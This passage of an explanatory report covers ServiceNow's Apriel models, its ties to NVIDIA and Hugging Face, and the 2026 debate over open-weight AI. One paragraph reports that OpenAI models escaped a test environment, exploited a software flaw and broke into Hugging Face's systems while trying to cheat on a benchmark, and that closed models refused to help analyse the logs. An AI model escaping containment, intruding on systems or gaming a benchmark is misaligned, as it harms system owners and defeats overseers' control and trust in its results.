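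ServiceNow says Apriel-1.6's pretraining stages took about 10,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the figure for Apriel-1.5. Faster chips can explain only part of the gap. The older figure may include fine-tuning, or Apriel-1.6 may have inherited some of its predecessor's training. ServiceNow's announcement describes the same procedure as before, including the added layers, which suggests that training started again from Pixtral. But *Super Apriel* (Ostapenko, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the model "a post-trained continuation of 1.5".

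Apriel-1.6 did include reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and penalised long-winded ones. It used over 30% fewer reasoning tokens than Apriel-1.5 and scored 57 on the same index. By the standards of late 2025, it was good at mathematics and following instructions but poor at longer programming jobs. It fixed 23% of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified test, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

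The model card for ServiceNow's *Apriel 1.6 15B Thinker* lists Fast-LLM and VeRL as the training software. VeRL is an outside project, so ServiceNow did not own all the software it used to train this model.

### Faster versions

ServiceNow has also worked on reducing the computation needed to run the models. Standard language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones and becomes slow in long texts. In *Apriel-H1* (2025), ServiceNow replaced attention in many layers with a faster method that keeps a fixed-size summary of the text. The company reports that this made the model 2.1 to 3.4 times faster.

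Super Apriel lets the operator trade quality for speed. Ostapenko and colleagues gave each of Apriel-1.6's 48 layers four interchangeable mechanisms, from full attention to substitutes that need much less compute, and trained the substitutes to imitate the original model. The download has 25 billion parameters, of which about 15 billion are active at a time. One recommended setting runs 2.9 times as fast as full attention with 96% of the quality, and another runs 10.7 times as fast with 77%. The fast settings are much worse at finding details in long texts, even though they save the most time on those texts.

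Training the substitutes took 266 billion tokens and about 70,000 H100-hours, seven times the GPU-hours ServiceNow reported for pretraining Apriel-1.6, which used faster chips. All 14 authors list ServiceNow as an affiliation, and none lists NVIDIA or Hugging Face. Three of them, Li, Denis Kocetkov and Joel Lamy-Poirier, had worked on BigCode.

### What happened to Apriel 2.0?

On 28 October 2025, at an NVIDIA conference in Washington, ServiceNow and NVIDIA announced Apriel 2.0, a model for AI agents in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. In its press release, ServiceNow (2025) described the model as "built on NVIDIA Nemotron". This could mean that ServiceNow started from a Nemotron model instead of a Mistral one, which would make it much more dependent on NVIDIA than before, or only that it used Nemotron data. The Letter Two's *ServiceNow and Nvidia Unveil Apriel 2.0, a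 Compact Open Model* (2025) reports that the model's post-training used data from both companies, which fits either reading. The use of NVIDIA's data does not imply that its staff did any of the training.

ServiceNow expected to have Apriel 2.0 in production by the first quarter of 2026. As of December 2026, there is no clear public sign that it did so or released the weights. The company may have put the model into its products under another name. Apriel 13B is a different model, although its card gives its version number as 2.0. ServiceNow released it seven weeks before announcing Apriel 2.0, and it handles only text. Apriel-1.6 has the image input promised for Apriel 2.0 and came out six weeks after the announcement, but ServiceNow continued to describe Apriel 2.0 as a separate, future model.

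ServiceNow and NVIDIA have continued their partnership in other areas, with a May 2026 agreement covering desktop agents and an open benchmark for testing agents. It is unclear whether ServiceNow contributed to NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models. Ostapenko and colleagues list Nemotron 3 Nano among the external models they compare with their own, which suggests that they, at least, did not work on it. ServiceNow has also kept buying from developers of closed models, and exactly a year after announcing Apriel 2.0 it agreed to put more of OpenAI's models into its products.

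### What does Hugging Face do?

Hugging Face seems to host the Apriel models and supply software for them. Nobody from the company is listed as a contributor to Apriel Nemotron, Apriel-1.5, Apriel-1.6 or Super Apriel. ServiceNow published its account of Apriel-1.6 on Hugging Face's website as a "Community Article", the site's label for posts by users.

Hugging Face's closest thing to a technical contribution is Transformers, its open-source library for loading and running models. The model cards for Apriel-1.5 and Apriel-1.6 both explain how to use it. But Transformers also supports many other models, and people can run Apriel-1.6 through other software and hosting services. Hugging Face recorded 168 downloads of Apriel-1.6 in one month, so the model's public audience on the site may be small.

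Users also give ServiceNow feedback on Hugging Face. After complaints about Apriel-1.5, the company simplified the format that marks where the model's reasoning ends and its answer begins. A user commenting on the Apriel-1.6 announcement reported that the new format did not work in two popular programs for running models, and that ServiceNow had left the complaints unanswered for a week.

### How does Apriel compare with BigCode?

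ServiceNow says it released its 2025 Apriel models under the MIT licence, which is more permissive than BigCode's OpenRAIL-M because it has no list of forbidden uses. The model cards include advice against producing harmful or unlawful content, but the licence does not require users to follow it.

Apriel is much less open about its training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Apriel* finds no information on Apriel-1.6's pretraining or fine-tuning data. That is slightly too harsh, since ServiceNow has published broad categories and some proportions. It has also put several datasets on Hugging Face, including 1.85 million reasoning examples. But ServiceNow has not published the full data mix for any of its 15-billion-parameter models, so programmers and researchers cannot search that mix as they can The Stack.

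This undercuts ServiceNow's statement that "the research community can reproduce our results completely". Outsiders can follow the published method with their own data, but they would get a different model. In the same article, ServiceNow says the data mix "remains closely guarded in high-performing commercial models", which also describes its own practice. Super Apriel comes closer to BigCode's standard because ServiceNow released the training code and logs with the weights, but it still did not release the data.

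ServiceNow's own staff build the Apriel models, whereas any qualified researcher could apply to join BigCode. Two Super Apriel authors list affiliations with Canadian universities and research institutes as well as with ServiceNow Research. ServiceNow does not seem to have published any rules for how it makes decisions about Apriel, but the technical reports name its own managers as the leads. Any influence NVIDIA might have would come from agreements that neither company has made public.

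## Where does ServiceNow stand in the debate over open-weight AI?

ServiceNow publicly supports open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, ServiceNow, Hugging Face and NVIDIA were among the first 25 signatories of a letter urging the US government not to restrict such models. But ServiceNow has said little about the policy beyond signing the letter, and in the same year it made two agreements to use more of OpenAI's closed models.

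### Before the letter

ServiceNow's earliest documented contact with policymakers about open AI came through BigCode. Members of the core team met the European Parliament's Innovation Lab to describe the project and answer questions. Hughes and colleagues date the meeting to 1 February 2022, but that must be a misprint, because BigCode did not launch until that September. Their chronology puts it after SantaCoder's release in December 2022, so it almost certainly took place in February 2023. They mention no request to the Parliament, which suggests a briefing rather than lobbying.

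ServiceNow was also a founding member of the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 to promote open AI. Sean Hughes of ServiceNow, the first author of BigCode's governance card, became co-leader of the alliance's working group on foundation models. In a 2024 interview with the alliance, he said ServiceNow had joined because it had built valuable products on StarCoder and wanted to repeat this kind of collaboration on a larger scale. He also gave a political reason, saying that AI had "no room for a winner-take-all approach".

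### The threat to Chinese models

The July letter responded to a debate in Washington about Chinese AI. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

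Four days before the letter, news reports said that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could sanction Chinese developers for stealing intellectual property, and that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) describes both threats. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) cites an earlier report that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to the Chinese companies' software.

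A ban would stop American businesses from using the models, while sanctions would target the companies that made them. It is less clear how sanctions would affect a business that had already downloaded the weights.

The government had also just shown that it could interrupt access to closed models. In June it issued an export-control order covering two Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not practically enforce a rule about users' nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Anthropic objected at the time that other models offered the same capability. The Next Web points out that this objection resembles the letter's case against restricting open models. The shutdown also illustrates the risk of depending on one supplier, since a business running downloaded weights could have carried on.

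### What the signatories argued

NVIDIA's three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July 2026. Its signatories compare open-weight models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

The signatories' main arguments are economic. Open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. An organisation can save the largest models for its hardest problems and run smaller ones for the rest. The signatories also expect more competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers can adapt a model, run it where they like and avoid depending on a single provider.

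On security, the signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The StarCoder2 paper made much the same concession in 2024. The signatories respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in open models, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

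The signatories also call distillation a common and legitimate technique, and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying of closed models rather than broad limits on the method. They ask policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

The economic case is fairly convincing, although the letter cites no data. The comparison with software is weaker. A programmer can read source code and fix a fault in it, but nobody can read billions of model parameters that way, so outsiders learn about a model mostly by testing it. Access to the training data would help, but the signatories defend only open weights. By that standard, Apriel is as open as StarCoder, even though ServiceNow has not published Apriel's full training data.

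Signatories also make no commitments, such as promising to release a model or dataset, so the letter was probably easier to sign. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, signed during the first weekend. Several large business-software companies, including SAP, Workday, Atlassian and Zendesk, had also signed by early August. ServiceNow was therefore typical of its industry in supporting the letter, though it signed earlier than most.

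Accounts differ on who led the effort. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credits NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang, but Willison writes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft "shepherded" it. The letter names no drafters, so ServiceNow's part in writing it, if any, is unknown.

The signatories do not mention China. Their request covers open models from any country, but a company could have signed out of concern for American models alone. That same week, Huang told Axios that American firms should be free to use Chinese models. ServiceNow's signature does not show whether the company agrees with him.

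### Where does Anthropic disagree?

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, saying the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought a ban would do little to prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

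Amodei has two main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the developer publishes the weights. The other is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here, because developers cannot easily add safeguards, monitor use or withdraw a model after release.

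| Issue | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open-weight models | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| Access, competition and customer control | Open weights improve all three | Largely agrees |
| Distillation | Protect the technique and target unlawful copying | Crack down on industrial-scale operations |
| Safety testing | Supports testing but does not ask for a legal requirement | Require it for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
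| Selling advanced chips to China | Not mentioned | Stop it |

The two sides are closer than the public argument suggested. Amodei objects to claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. The signatories made weaker claims, writing that openness "may be" an important path to safety and that defenders need capable models. They did not write that defenders would gain more than attackers.

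Amodei's views on distillation are also compatible in principle with those of the letter's signatories, since he endorses their call for targeted legal and commercial measures. They might still disagree about particular cases, because the signatories do not define unlawful copying and Amodei does not say how large an operation must be to count as industrial.

The main disagreement is about what should happen before a developer releases a powerful model. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, so that a regulator could act before harm occurred. He does not explain what would happen to a model that failed. If the government could block its release, the signatories might well consider that one of the premature restrictions they oppose. Amodei also accepts that testing would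 have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

An incident in July gives the letter some support on cybersecurity. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so the company used open models it could run itself. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* treats the incident as a live test of Amodei's argument. The incident shows that defenders can need a model they control, but not that open models help defenders more overall. Closed developers could fix this particular problem by giving trusted defenders special access.

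Amodei's case is strongest in biology, which the letter does not discuss. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would favour the attacker. He says testing should determine whether this worry is justified.

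A company can support the letter without opposing all controls. OpenAI signed it, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 28 July letter from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

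### What do the three partners gain from open models?

All three partners have commercial reasons to favour open models, but this doesn't prove they signed for those reasons. Their public releases began years before the dispute.

NVIDIA benefits from almost any increase in the number of people running AI. As Tom's Hardware explains, downloaded models often run on companies' own machines or in regional clouds, whose owners don't make their own alternative to NVIDIA's chips. Google and Amazon do make such chips, but they also signed the letter, so selling NVIDIA hardware cannot be the only commercial reason for supporting open weights. NVIDIA would lose more than its partners would from Amodei's proposal to stop selling powerful chips to China, an issue the letter does not address.

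NVIDIA also publishes its own Nemotron models. The largest in mid-2026, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had 550 billion parameters and scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6. At the time of the letter, a ban on Chinese models would have removed a strong competitor to Nemotron. NVIDIA's chief executive opposed a ban anyway, which suggests that the company cares more about demand for its chips than about protecting its models.

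Hugging Face depends on developers publishing models, which bring people to its website. According to the newsletter siliconsandstudio, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the site over the previous year, ahead of American models at 36.5%. If these figures are right, a ban would affect the national group of models with the most downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of revenue, however, so the financial damage is hard to estimate.

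ServiceNow has an interest in the debate as both a builder and a buyer of models. It sells applications, and the signatories twice call for strong "application layers", the software that uses models. Cheaper models would reduce ServiceNow's costs, and good open ones would probably improve its bargaining position with OpenAI and other suppliers.

The passage on distillation also matters to ServiceNow, which trained Apriel-1.5 on solutions from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary use of the technique. Broad limits on distillation could therefore have disrupted ServiceNow's work, while a ban on Chinese models alone would probably have caused less trouble.

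Mandatory testing would probably be a small burden for ServiceNow. Amodei supports proposals that exempt less capable models, and a 15-billion-parameter Apriel model would almost certainly fall below any threshold meant for frontier models.

### The agreements with OpenAI

Six months before the letter, ServiceNow had agreed to make OpenAI's models "a preferred intelligence capability" for its customers. OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement on 20 January. The deal brought GPT-5.2, a closed model, into ServiceNow's platform for tasks such as answering employees' questions, summarising cases and building automated workflows. The companies also planned to add direct speech-to-speech conversation.

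ServiceNow's agreement with OpenAI runs for three years, according to Fox Business' *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI in three-year push to transform enterprise AI*. The analyst Kirkpatrick (2026) mentions a revenue commitment in *ServiceNow Bets on OpenAI to Power Agentic Enterprise Workflows* and describes the deal as structured around customer uptake. OpenAI's announcement gives no sums, so outsiders cannot compare ServiceNow's spending on closed models with its spending on Apriel.

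On 28 October, ServiceNow and OpenAI expanded their partnership. OpenAI described a new integration that lets people use ServiceNow within ChatGPT, and said that all ServiceNow employees would get ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex, which shares its name with the model BigCode originally aimed to match. ServiceNow still wanted OpenAI's products despite having the older StarCoder tools and Apriel.

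These agreements are consistent with the letter. Its signatories expect organisations to use frontier models for the hardest problems, and Huang wrote in his post promoting the letter that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. The agreements show that ServiceNow supports open models but doesn't prefer them for every use.

### What ServiceNow says itself

ServiceNow gave its fullest recent account of its position a month after the letter, in *Flexible by design* (Sigler, 2026). Sigler, who runs the company's AI platform, writes that ServiceNow keeps a portfolio of models, tests them on customers' actual workflows and chooses among them by accuracy, speed and overall performance. He recommends frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others for AI agents' most demanding work. He also promises open-weight models to every customer, and lists Now LLM, StarCoder, Apriel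 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS among those ServiceNow has hosted.

His case for open weights is narrower than the letter's. He argues that they give customers visibility and control over where a model runs, which helps those with strict rules on data storage. He doesn't mention the letter, a ban on Chinese models, distillation or mandatory testing. ServiceNow does not seem to have explained elsewhere why it signed.

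The control Sigler offers also differs from what the letter promises. The signatories describe organisations running models on their own infrastructure, while Sigler describes models "hosted" by ServiceNow. His customers can switch off a model provider or override ServiceNow's choice, but they still need ServiceNow to run their workflows. Making models easy to replace may thus reduce customers' dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic, but not on ServiceNow. That would benefit the company, though Sigler presents the arrangement as a way to protect customers from rapid changes in AI.

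### Who manages the risks?

After the letter, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with Microsoft, IBM, Dell and others to make open models safer to use and to build open tools for cyber defence, as Sweezy (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*. It is unclear whether ServiceNow joined.

In October, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance for businesses that use open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces the guidance as a shared list of risks with matching tests and controls. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) highlights its advice to verify a model's origin before testing it, and then to add one's own safety controls.

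NVIDIA followed this on 1 December with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding a model's weaknesses, training it further to reduce them and testing it again. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, names Cisco and Goodfire as contributors. Cisco supplied models and tools for tasks such as protecting personal data and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on ways to detect harmful intent from a model's internal activity. The report does not mention ServiceNow, and it is unclear whether ServiceNow had any part in the October guidance.

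The guidance is relevant to ServiceNow whether or not the company helped write it. A business that downloads Apriel from Hugging Face is responsible for checking and protecting the model. When ServiceNow hosts an open model for its customers, it takes on much of that work.
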